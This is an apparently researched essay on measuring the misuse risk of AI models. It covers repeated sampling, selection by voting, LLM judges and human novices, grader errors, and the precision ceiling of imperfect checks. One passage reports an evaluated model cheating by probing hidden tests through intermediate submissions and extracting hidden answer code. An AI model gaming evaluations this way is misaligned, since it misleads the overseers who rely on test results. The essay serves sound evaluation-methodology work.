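In the *milestone method*, an evaluator divides a task into stages, estimates the chance of completing each stage once the previous ones are done, and multiplies the results. If a task has two stages and the model completes each 10% of the time, the estimate is 1%. In 100 full runs, the evaluator would expect one success, and only about ten runs would reach the second stage. Starting 100 runs from the end of the first stage gives a much steadier estimate.

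Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with 100 full runs on each of ten tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. The true success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on just one task when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order. It fell outside on seven tasks when they counted every run that reached the right final answer. The method consistently underestimated this second rate because runs often succeeded by another route, such as completing the stages in a different order. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks with a natural sequence, so the problem is probably worse for open-ended work.

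*Expert best-of-N* is for tasks where the model can't complete a milestone. At each step, the model generates N continuations, ordered from most to least probable, and a human expert chooses the first one that seems to make progress. The estimated probability that the model succeeds unaided is the product, over all steps, of 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the position of the chosen continuation. Choosing the first continuation multiplies the estimate by 1/2, and choosing the third multiplies it by 1/12.

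The factor is at most 1/2, even for a step that the model always gets right, so the estimate for a task with ten trivial steps is at most 1 in 1,024. On the ten test tasks, the estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly with the true rates. Højmark and colleagues consider the method unreliable for safety decisions.

Both methods underestimate p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and so understate the risk. When successes are rare, the probability that any of k attempts succeeds is roughly k times p, so an estimate of p that is ten times too low makes the any-of-k estimate about ten times too low.

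### Credit for guessing

Any-of-k success can also greatly overestimate what a misuser gains. On a question with four options, someone who guesses at random is right 25% of the time, but has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. With ten options, that chance is still 65%. The list of options already contains the correct answer, so a model that produces every option in turn gives a misuser no new information.

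Guessing can make a model that knows nothing score higher than one that knows some of the answers. Suppose one model guesses at random on every four-option question. Another knows the answers to a quarter of the questions and, on each of the rest, repeats the same wrong answer at every attempt. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 25%, but with ten attempts per question the first scores 94% and the second still scores 25%. On multiple-choice questions, any-of-k success therefore partly measures how much a model's answers vary, and raising the temperature can increase the score without making the model more useful.

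Subtracting the guessing score works poorly when that score is 94%. It is better to remove the multiple-choice options and ask for a written answer, or to report only single-attempt success. Guessing can also succeed on short written answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 random guesses is correct. An evaluator should calculate the guessing score for the largest k they plan to report.

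### Wrong outputs that the grader passes

The grader is whatever marks outputs as correct, such as a set of tests, a human expert or another model. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of incorrect outputs, the measured single-attempt success rate rises by at most one percentage point, which few people would notice. But the grader has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 incorrect outputs, so with 100 attempts, a task that the model can't do at all would usually count as solved.

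When the model has a small chance of success, false passes can account for most of the measured success. If the true success rate is 0.1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 10%, but the measured figure with the same grader would be 67%.

These figures assume that the grader makes errors at the same rate on every task. If it instead passed every output on one task in a hundred and made no errors on the rest, its errors would inflate any-of-k success by only one percentage point, however large k was. The evaluator therefore needs to know how errors are distributed across tasks as well as how common they are. Adding more graders won't necessarily remove the errors, because graders often make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language models acting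 as judges.

When only one or two of a task's 200 outputs pass, those passes have a large effect on any-of-100 success and are few enough for an expert to read. Evaluators should have them checked by hand before reporting the result. Graders can also reject correct outputs, which makes any-of-k success too low, so evaluators should check a sample of the failures too.

A model may also pass a test by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in June that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts that involved cheating (METR, 2026). In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

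METR was measuring a 50% time horizon, which is a different quantity from any-of-k success. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The three ways of scoring the cheating gave very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
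|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

Repeated sampling would make an any-of-k figure even more sensitive to cheating, because one undetected cheat marks a task as solved. If a model cheated successfully in 2% of its attempts at every task, it would appear to solve 87% of tasks within 100 attempts, even if it could not do any of them. For a claim about misuse, cheating should normally count as failure unless the same trick would work outside the test.

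### Choices to fix before sampling

Evaluators should write these choices down before seeing the results, because making them afterward can greatly change the measured any-of-k success rate, even if they falsify nothing.

The value of k should reflect how many outputs the misuser could realistically draw, and n should be several times larger if the budget allows. When n equals k, the estimator gives each task either 0% or 100%, and the formula loses its advantage. The evaluator should also fix n before sampling, because someone who stops at the first success will estimate a 10% success rate as 26% on average.

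The best temperature rises with k, so evaluators should choose it for each k on a separate set of tasks. For some rival models, Chen and colleagues reported the best score from two or three temperatures. This inflates those models' scores because some of the difference between temperatures is luck.

Evaluators also need to choose prompts carefully. METR believes that the prompts in agent software and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If a misuser would probably reword the question between attempts, the evaluator can write a set of prompts in advance and choose one at random for each sample. The samples then remain independent draws from the same mixture, so the estimator is still unbiased.

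A token budget limits how much a model can write in each attempt, and an attempt that runs out of tokens usually counts as a failure. If the total number of tokens is fixed, the evaluator has to choose between many short attempts and fewer long ones. A hundred attempts of 2,000 tokens use the same total as ten of 20,000, but on a task that takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the short attempts may all fail.

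Average any-of-k success depends on the mix of tasks. Adding easy tasks raises it, and adding tasks that no current model can do lowers it, even if the model stays the same. The evaluator should decide in advance which tasks to include and how to weight each type, and should publish the number of correct outputs for every task. Others can then recompute the average with different weights and see how many tasks had no successes.

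## Estimating the success of the output actually selected

To estimate how often a misuser would act on a correct output, an evaluator must have a stand-in for the misuser choose an output for each task, and then grade the choices. The stand-in can be a simple rule, another model or a person. Results can differ by tens of percentage points between stand-ins, so the evaluator has to work out which ones the misuser could match.

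### Running every selector on the same outputs

The evaluator draws k outputs for each task once, saves them, and has every selector choose from that saved set. If each selector had fresh samples, one could look better just because it happened to get better ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) fixed the pool of candidates for this reason. Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise, since only the tasks on which two selectors score differently can show which is better.

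Whoever selects the output should not see the answer key, but should see everything a real user would, including the model's reasoning and any confidence it expresses, because these may help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who wants results for smaller values of k can reuse the same pool of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew 100 random subsets of each size from its saved samples and averaged the results.

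| Selector | What it picks | What the actor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | Any output | Nothing |
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Many samples, with answers short enough to match |
| The model's own ranking | The output the model itself scores highest | More queries to the model, or its token probabilities |
| Reward model | The output with the best score from a model trained to rate answers | A suitable reward model and a computer to run it |
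| LLM judge | The output that a language model prefers when asked to compare or grade them | Access to a capable model |
| Novice with internet access | The output that looks best after reading and searching | Time |
| Expert | The output that agrees with what they know | Training in the field, or someone who has it |

Nobody needs to run the random pick. Its success rate is the share of correct outputs in each task's pool, averaged over tasks.

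### Which selector sets the estimate

Before testing, the evaluator should write down what kind of actor they are assuming. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the actor by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to fixing the analysis plan before a medical trial. The attributes largely determine which selectors the actor can use. For example, running a reward model takes some technical skill, and a group is more likely than a lone novice to include an expert.

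The estimate for each actor should come from the strongest selector that actor could obtain. Suppose an evaluator measures selected success of 5% for a random pick, 9% for a majority vote, 11% for unaided novices, 14% for an LLM judge and 40% for an expert. The estimate for a novice working alone is 14%, because a novice can ask a model to judge. If the novice could consult an expert, the estimate is 40%.

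Misusers without an answer key can still get evidence about which selector is strongest by reading published comparisons or trying selectors on harmless questions with known answers. Evaluators who assume that misusers find the strongest one may overstate the risk somewhat, but they avoid the serious underestimate that could come from assuming a poor one. Evaluators should also test likely combinations of selectors, since a novice who sees the vote counts and the judge's scores may choose better than any of the three alone.

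The strongest selector is the one with the best average over all tasks. Evaluators shouldn't count a task as solved whenever any selector picked a correct output, because the misuser wouldn't know which selector to trust on that task. Picking the best of several selectors also favours lucky ones, especially with few tasks. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the selector on half the tasks and measuring its success on the other half.

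### The 2024 result on sampling without a verifier

Brown and colleagues published the best-known demonstration that the success rate of the selected answer can stop improving while any-of-k success keeps rising. They sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct 10,000 times on each of 128 random problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They then selected answers in three ways: by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores.

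Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised any-of-k success from 82.9% to 98.44%, but raised the best selection method's success only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra samples therefore produced a correct answer for about 20 more problems, but the best selection method solved only about one more. The model's single-attempt success rate on these problems was about 27%, so selection efficiency fell from about 24% to 20%.

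The researchers also checked whether the samples contained signal the selectors had missed. They read 105 chains of reasoning that led to the expected answer on grade-school word problems, and judged 96 of them sound. Even on problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were sound. Someone who could follow the arithmetic would therefore often have had good reason to accept a correct answer. But the researchers didn't grade the reasoning behind wrong answers, so it's unclear how often a reader would have rejected those.

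These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the generator and the reward model were both small models from 2024 and a misuser today has access to much stronger judges. Voting stalls for a more basic reason that also applies to new models.

### Why voting stalls

If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%, a majority vote over three samples is right only 22% of the time, because at least two of the three have to be correct. With 11 samples, the vote is right 8% of the time, although there is a 98% chance that at least one sample is correct. With 101 samples, the vote is practically never right.

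Now suppose the model is again right 30% of the time, but its wrong answers are split evenly among seven alternatives, each given 10% of the time. In a batch of 100, the correct answer appears about 30 times and each wrong one about ten times, so the correct answer nearly always wins the vote. A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time on both questions. Choosing the most common of 100 answers raises that rate to almost 100% on the question with scattered errors and lowers it to almost zero on the one with a single repeated error.

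As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the *modal answer*, the one the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick prove that the success of voting across a set of tasks therefore approaches the share of tasks whose modal answer is correct. Further sampling can't raise this limit because it doesn't change the modal answer. In a set split equally between the two kinds of question above, the limit is 50%, while any-of-k success approaches 100%.

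On the 500 competition problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, voting with Llama-3.2-1B levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. This was 43 points below any-of-256 success. The gap was smaller on the easier grade-school problems in Brown and colleagues' logs, where voting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off at 87% and any-of-10,000 success was 100%.

A correct answer can win the vote with less than half of the samples if the wrong samples are split among different answers. In the logs for the 500 problems, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, and more than half of the vote's successes came from the other 80%. An evaluator who assumes that voting works only above 50% accuracy would have predicted less than half the actual success rate.

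A few dozen samples per task are often enough for evaluators to estimate the success rate that voting approaches as samples increase, though tasks whose two most common answers are nearly tied need more. Any-of-k success, by contrast, can keep rising far beyond the number of samples evaluators can collect.

If the dangerous questions have short answers, such as a number or the name of a reagent, even a complete novice can vote by choosing the most common answer among the samples, so the evaluator shouldn't use the success rate of a random pick as the estimate. Voting is harder with long procedures, because two correct ones rarely match word for word. The novice would have to judge which procedures are equivalent, though a language model may be able to do that for them.

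### Votes across several models

A misuser might have access to several models, and if these make different mistakes, agreement between them is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between repeated samples from one model. Liu tested this by drawing 12 candidates per problem from the open model Qwen3-235B. That model and three from other developers then solved each problem independently, and their most common answer determined which candidate was picked.

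| Selector | AIME 2024, 30 competition mathematics problems | GPQA, 198 graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model scoring its own candidates | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Majority vote over the 12 candidates | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Panel of four models | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Any of the 12 | 56.7% | 53.0% |

On the mathematics problems, the panel found a correct candidate every time there was one. Its 20-point lead over the ordinary vote amounts to six problems, because the set is small. On the science questions, the panel beat the vote by only 2.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Liu attributes the weaker result to mistakes that the models share. All four models gave the same wrong answer on about 3% of the science questions, and on 14% of the questions in a broader test with up to ten options. On those questions, a misuser who saw the models agree would have had no warning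 that the answer was wrong.

However, the panel also answered the problems itself. Its most common answer was right on 70.0% of the mathematics problems, while the pool contained a correct candidate for only 56.7%. A misuser with access to the panel would have done better to ignore the 12 candidates and use the panel's answer. An evaluator who credits the whole result to repeated sampling from Qwen would overstate what sampling adds, because much of the ability came from the other models. If the misuser already has those models, the baseline should include them.

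### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can choose among long procedures because judging doesn't require answers to match. According to *V1* (2026), models rank their own solutions better when they compare them in pairs than when they score each one alone. An evaluator who tries only one method may therefore underestimate how well the judge can select.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) improved a judge without giving it new information. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare attempts at command-line tasks. A standard judge that gives each attempt a whole-number score rated 27% of pairs as ties. They instead averaged over all possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. Accuracy at ranking a successful attempt above a failed one rose from 73.1% to 77.5%, and to 78.3% when they also combined three grading criteria. When selecting an attempt,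 they arranged the initial comparisons so that each attempt appeared once first and once second, because models may favour one position.

That level of accuracy could help a misuser a lot. Suppose a judge ranks a correct output above an incorrect one in 78% of pairs, and its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Given 100 outputs, five of them correct, the output it scored highest would be correct nearly 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick.

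Real judges can do much worse, because the wrong answers they rate highest may be the most persuasive ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a small judge model choosing among 16 programs for each problem without being able to run them. With one program per problem, the judge approved 47% of the programs, and 27% passed the hidden tests. When it chose the best of 16, it approved about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed. With a judge 4.7 times larger, the approval rate still exceeded the pass rate by 38 percentage points. Judges from other developers became much stricter or more lenient depending on the wording of the prompt, so evaluators should try several prompts on separate tasks before choosing one.

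Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) proposes a knockout tournament in which several judges vote on each pair, assessing different aspects such as logic or knowledge of the field. The paper notes that the classical argument for majority voting assumes independent voters, while language models share errors. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39, making their votes equivalent to about two independent ones.

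Reward models have a similar weakness outside their training domain. Liu found that the strongest of four trained verifiers matched the panel on mathematics, its training domain, but did worse than the panel on science. If a reward model trained on mathematics does poorly on biology questions, its training may be the reason, and one trained on biology might do much better.

All of these comparisons need any-of-k success measured on the same pool of attempts as the selected output. Kwok and colleagues report that their method solved 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, and that at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9%. But the 98.9% comes from pooling attempts by every system on the benchmark's leaderboard, so the difference between the two figures isn't the selection gap.

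### Letting the model check its own work

Some evaluations have the model submit its first answer without checking it. METR's example guidelines on drawing out a model's full capabilities treat this as a flaw in the test setup. They distinguish real limitations from *spurious failures*, which a little training or better software would fix. One example of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer unchecked despite having plenty of its token budget left.

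In the guidelines, METR recommends that evaluators remove spurious failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by correcting the mistake and letting the run continue, or by counting the run as a success. It also recommends using the best-performing version of the model and its software. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

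A misuser can ask the model to check its work by adding a sentence to the prompt. If an evaluator leaves this self-checking out, a low score may reflect the setup more than the model, and a safety claim based on that score may depend on the misuser never thinking to ask for a check. Evaluators should therefore measure single-attempt success with self-checking included, and then measure what selecting among several outputs adds.

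Self-checking doesn't always help, though. In Liu's test, the model was worse at choosing among its own answers than a simple vote. Counting every unchecked wrong answer as a success would assume that the model could have found the mistake, so rerunning the task is better. Checking also takes tokens, and the guidelines mention agents that run out because they check each step too carefully. The budget should cover both the work and the check.

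METR considers a failure caused by a model's habits spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the field could spot and correct it. A novice misuser could presumably do the same, so an evaluator who leaves such failures in the results is assuming a misuser who doesn't read the output.

### What is known about people as selectors

A brief search of preprints found no study that measures how often non-experts pick a correct answer from a set of model answers to expert questions. The closest studies suggest that people can be surprisingly poor at choosing between answers.

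In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had several models and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, but they often scored below the best model working alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, they averaged 0.422 and the best model 0.605. Most (83.1%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Human involvement did sometimes help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211.

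The participants wrote their own questions to the models and could work out answers themselves, so their scores don't measure only how well they chose between outputs. But the study is a good reason not to base the estimate on a novice test alone. If novices do worse than a simple rule such as trusting the best model, the evaluator should use the rule's success rate, because a misuser could follow the rule too.

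People who know a field can also choose badly. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players answered a question, looked at suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. When the team's first answer was wrong, one system agreed with it, and the other system was correct, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The systems' stated confidence barely helped settle disagreements between people and AI. When neither the players nor the systems started with the right answer, the team still reached it 5.5% of the time, which no selector limited to the existing answers could have done.

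Experts may do much better in their own field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, points out that users with domain knowledge can critically assess incorrect outputs, but it didn't test this because all its participants were novices.

### Designing a novice selection test

An evaluator can use harmless questions to test how well novices pick correct answers, so that participants don't see dangerous material. Suitable tasks might come from veterinary medicine, soil chemistry or routine laboratory troubleshooting. They should resemble the dangerous tasks in answer length, how often the model is right, and how hard the answers are to check online. If a textbook page answers each harmless question but nothing similar exists for the dangerous ones, the test will overstate how well novices would pick correct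 answers to the dangerous ones.

Suppose the evaluator shows each participant eight outputs per question. If the model is right 5% of the time and the outputs are random draws, only about a third of the sets will contain a correct one. It is more efficient to show mostly sets that contain both correct and incorrect outputs, then multiply participants' success rate on them by how often such sets would occur. Sets in which all eight outputs are correct count as certain successes. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested language models on sets of four candidates with exactly one correct, which appeared equally often in each position. This gives a 25% baseline for guessing, but real sets may contain several correct outputs or none.

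A misuser with 100 outputs could avoid reading them all by grouping identical answers or having an LLM judge draw up a shortlist. To estimate success with 100 outputs, the evaluator should filter them the same way, then show participants the shortlist and how many outputs gave each answer. Showing participants eight random outputs would measure only how well a person does with eight outputs.

Participants shouldn't know how many of the outputs are correct, and the staff running the sessions shouldn't know which ones are. Zhang and colleagues withheld most of the answer keys from the researchers who collected their data. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes a study that hid the source of each response and showed the responses in random order. The evaluator should also hide the sources and randomize the order, but should leave the wording and formatting unchanged, since a real misuser would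 see them.

Gor and colleagues recorded each team's own answer before showing any AI suggestions, and a selection test should do the same. If participants' own answers were already right, choosing a matching output shows that they could solve the problem, not that they could recognise a solution. These first answers also give a baseline for measuring uplift.

Time and pay affect how hard people try. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) paid online workers $0.84 per multiple-choice question to pick the correct options. They had to spend at least two minutes on each question and could search the web, but not use language models. A misuser with two weeks would make far more effort. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the participants on the written tasks by the hour, with no reward for being right, which reduced the temptation to cheat but gave them less reason to persist. A selection test should pay a bonus for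 each correct pick and allow hours for a difficult question. It should also record the participant's current choice at intervals, because if success is still rising when time runs out, the result is a lower bound.

The evaluator should run one group with web search only and another that can also use language models. A real novice would have the models, but the group without them shows how much the person contributes. Logging all model use on the test platform helps keep the groups separate. A third group, made up of experts who work from the same sets of outputs, shows how much a misuser could gain by finding a knowledgeable person to help.

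To compare participants' picks with random ones, the evaluator subtracts the share of correct outputs in each set from the participants' success rate on that set, then averages the differences. If two of the eight outputs in a set are correct, for example, a random pick succeeds 25% of the time. The test needs about 160 independent picks to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 25% to 35%. It will need more in practice, because picks by the same person or on the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

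A small test that finds no difference from guessing provides little reassurance. If participants get ten of 40 picks right on such sets, they score 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. A safety claim should use the upper end of that range.

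## How good a check must be before the bound fails

Someone who picks blindly succeeds at the single-attempt rate, however many outputs they draw. But a misuser may be able to check outputs by running a test, looking up a fact or asking another model. Even an imperfect check can make a set of mostly wrong outputs useful. Whether it does depends mainly on how rarely it accepts a wrong output.

### The precision ceiling

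Suppose a check accepts or rejects each output. Its *true-accept rate*, t, is the chance that it accepts a correct output, and its *false-accept rate*, f, is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The misuser draws N outputs, checks them all and acts on a randomly chosen accepted output. If the check accepts none, the misuser fails.

With a single-attempt rate of p, the chance that an output is both correct and accepted is a = tp. The chance that it is wrong and accepted is f(1 − p), so the check accepts any given output with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and accepts at least one of N with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. An accepted output is correct with probability a/s, and choosing at random among several accepted outputs doesn't change that. Selected success is therefore

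(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Drawing more outputs raises only the second factor, the chance of having an output to act on. Once that chance is close to one, selected success levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

The proof of the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* assumes that, on a given task, each output and its verdict are independent of the other outputs and verdicts. This holds if each output comes from a fresh session and a fixed test checks it, but not if a person compares the outputs with each other or becomes more lenient after rejecting fifty in a row. The three rates may differ between tasks, so the formula applies to one task at a time.

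For a task with p = 5% and t = 90%, it gives:

| False-accept rate | Success with 10 outputs | Success with 100 outputs | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| 1% | 35% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| 0 | 37% | 99% | 100% |

With ten outputs, the last three checks perform almost identically. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that wrong acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most N × f × (1 − p), which is small when N is small. The checks' results differ clearly only when there are enough outputs to make wrong acceptances likely. An evaluator who tests a check on a few outputs per task may therefore learn little about how well it would work for someone with hundreds. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, for imperfect checks in general, results at small budgets usually can't be used to predict results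 at large ones.

A check can reduce the chance of success for someone with only one output, because it sometimes rejects a correct one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that when a software-repair agent produced a single patch per task, discarding the patches that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. A misuser could avoid this loss by acting on the rejected output anyway.

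### The ratio a signal needs

The ceiling is easier to work with as odds, meaning the chance that an output is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. Among accepted outputs, these chances are in the proportion tp to f(1 − p), so

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f

This is Bayes' rule, which *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses to build a general theory of how unreliable problem-solvers can produce reliable answers. The fraction t/f is the check's *likelihood ratio*, which measures how informative an acceptance is. A ratio of 1 means an acceptance carries no information.

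At p = 5%, the odds that an output is correct are 1 to 19 before checking. A check with t = 90% and f = 10% has a ratio t/f of 9, which raises the odds to 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. The ratio has to be 19 for an accepted output to be as likely right as wrong. A check that accepts 90% of correct outputs reaches that ratio only if it accepts no more than 4.7% of wrong ones.

The evaluator can use this to test a reassuring result. They decide what level of selected success would change their conclusion, then divide the odds at that level by the odds at p to find the ratio that would produce it.

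| Single-attempt success | Ratio needed for 10% | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |

The reassuring conclusion fails if the assumed actor could obtain a check with a ratio this high and can draw enough outputs. When p is 5% and the limit is 10%, a check needs a ratio of only 2.1. When p is 0.1% and the limit is 50%, very few checks would be good enough.

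A low true-accept rate offers little protection. Suppose a novice recognises a correct procedure only one time in ten, when it happens to match a published example, but accepts a wrong one only one time in a thousand. The ratio of true-accept to false-accept rates is 100, and the ceiling is 84%. The novice would check about 168 outputs on average before accepting one, which may be tedious but is feasible. Drawing more outputs can compensate for a low true-accept rate but not for a high false-accept rate.

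A misuser who can act on several accepted outputs needs a check with a lower ratio. With three trials at p = 5%, they have an even chance of at least one success if 21% of accepted outputs are correct, which takes a ratio of about 5. An evaluator who compares a check's ratio with 19 is therefore assuming that the misuser gets one trial. The three-trial calculation assumes that the misuser can tell when a trial has worked.

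### What happens when wrong outputs pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much the precision ceiling limits real models. Their check was the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of short programming problems. They then used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to identify which passing programs were correct. They had at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

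Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a seemingly opposite pattern. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because these figures are false-accept rates, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues mostly report the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 85% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. At those false-accept rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs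 and 95% of the strong model's would be correct. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them. Papers use "false positive rate" for both quantities, and an evaluator who puts the wrong one into the formula will get a meaningless ceiling.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when acting on a wrong program does harm. They gave a passing program a value of 1 if it was correct, subtracted between 0 and 8 if it was wrong, and counted 0 if no program passed. The attempts carried no penalty. Even so, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty for a wrong program was high enough. When that penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models.

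Later attempts are worse than earlier ones, even though each is a fresh draw from the same model, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones. The paper illustrates this with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, so a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After one rejected attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two, to 97%. If the loss from a wrong program equals the gain from a correct one, a third attempt produces a net loss on average.

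Misusers can have reason to draw more than ten outputs. The best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was small. A misuser may also value one success far more than they mind a failure, in which case the cost ratio is close to zero and further attempts remain worthwhile. The low optimum therefore applies only if failed trials carry a high penalty, although the precision ceiling applies whatever the misuser values.

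### How informative measured checks are

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on the automatic checks used in training reasoning models, collects error rates for several kinds of check. The table below compares two of them with rates from the work already described. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The last column shows the ceiling each ratio would give on a task where a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time.

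| Check | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Ratio | Ceiling at p = 5% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LLM judge drawn at random from eight, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 1.8 | 9% | *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* |
| An LLM judge, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 12% | *Checking the Checkers* |
| Unit tests, HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 4 | 17% | Stroebl and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30 | 62% | *Checking the Checkers* |

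The first three checks fall far short of 19, though the second and third would be enough to double a 5% success rate. The reward model exceeds 19 even though it rejects nearly two-fifths of correct answers. But its false-accept rate comes from answers that researchers corrupted on purpose, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) argues that a check's false-accept rate is usable only if it is measured on the generating model's own errors. It cites a study of 14 open models in which models missed 64.5% of their errors when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. An evaluator who tests a check on invented mistakes will therefore probably overestimate how informative it would be for a misuser.

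All four rows come from mathematics or programming, so they provide little evidence about checks on other work, such as laboratory procedures. They do show that a language model's verdict on whether an answer is right can be much less informative than its confidence suggests.

### Asking more judges

Weak checks could together overturn a conclusion if their ratios multiplied. Aksu proves that they do when a misuser accepts only outputs that pass every check and the checks err independently. Two checks that each have a ratio of 9 would then have a combined ratio of 81, enough to raise 5% to 81%.

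The errors of language models used as judges are far from independent, which is why a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* were accepted by at least six of eight judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and reports that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

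Han calculates how correlation between checks affects someone who requires every check to accept. Wrong outputs that have passed several checks are the most likely to pass the next, so each further check adds less. In his main example, each check accepts 30% of wrong outputs and all correct ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. At p = 5%, five such checks would have a combined ratio of 412 and raise success to 96% if they were independent. With the correlation, the combined ratio is about 20 and success is 52%, and ten checks raise it to only 74%.

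The combined ratio is also limited if some wrong outputs pass every check. When 10% of wrong outputs do so, no number of checks can raise the ratio above 10, so the ceiling at p = 5% is 34%. To reach a ratio of 19, fewer than one wrong output in 19 can pass every check. The evaluator can look for such outputs by running all the available checks on the model's wrong answers and counting how many pass them all.

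Taking a majority vote among judges, instead of requiring them all to accept, can lower precision. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of fooling a judge, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. One judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A large panel accepts all of the first group and none of the second, so it accepts 60%. If each correct answer convinces either every judge or none, the panel accepts the same share of correct answers as one judge does, so the ceiling falls.

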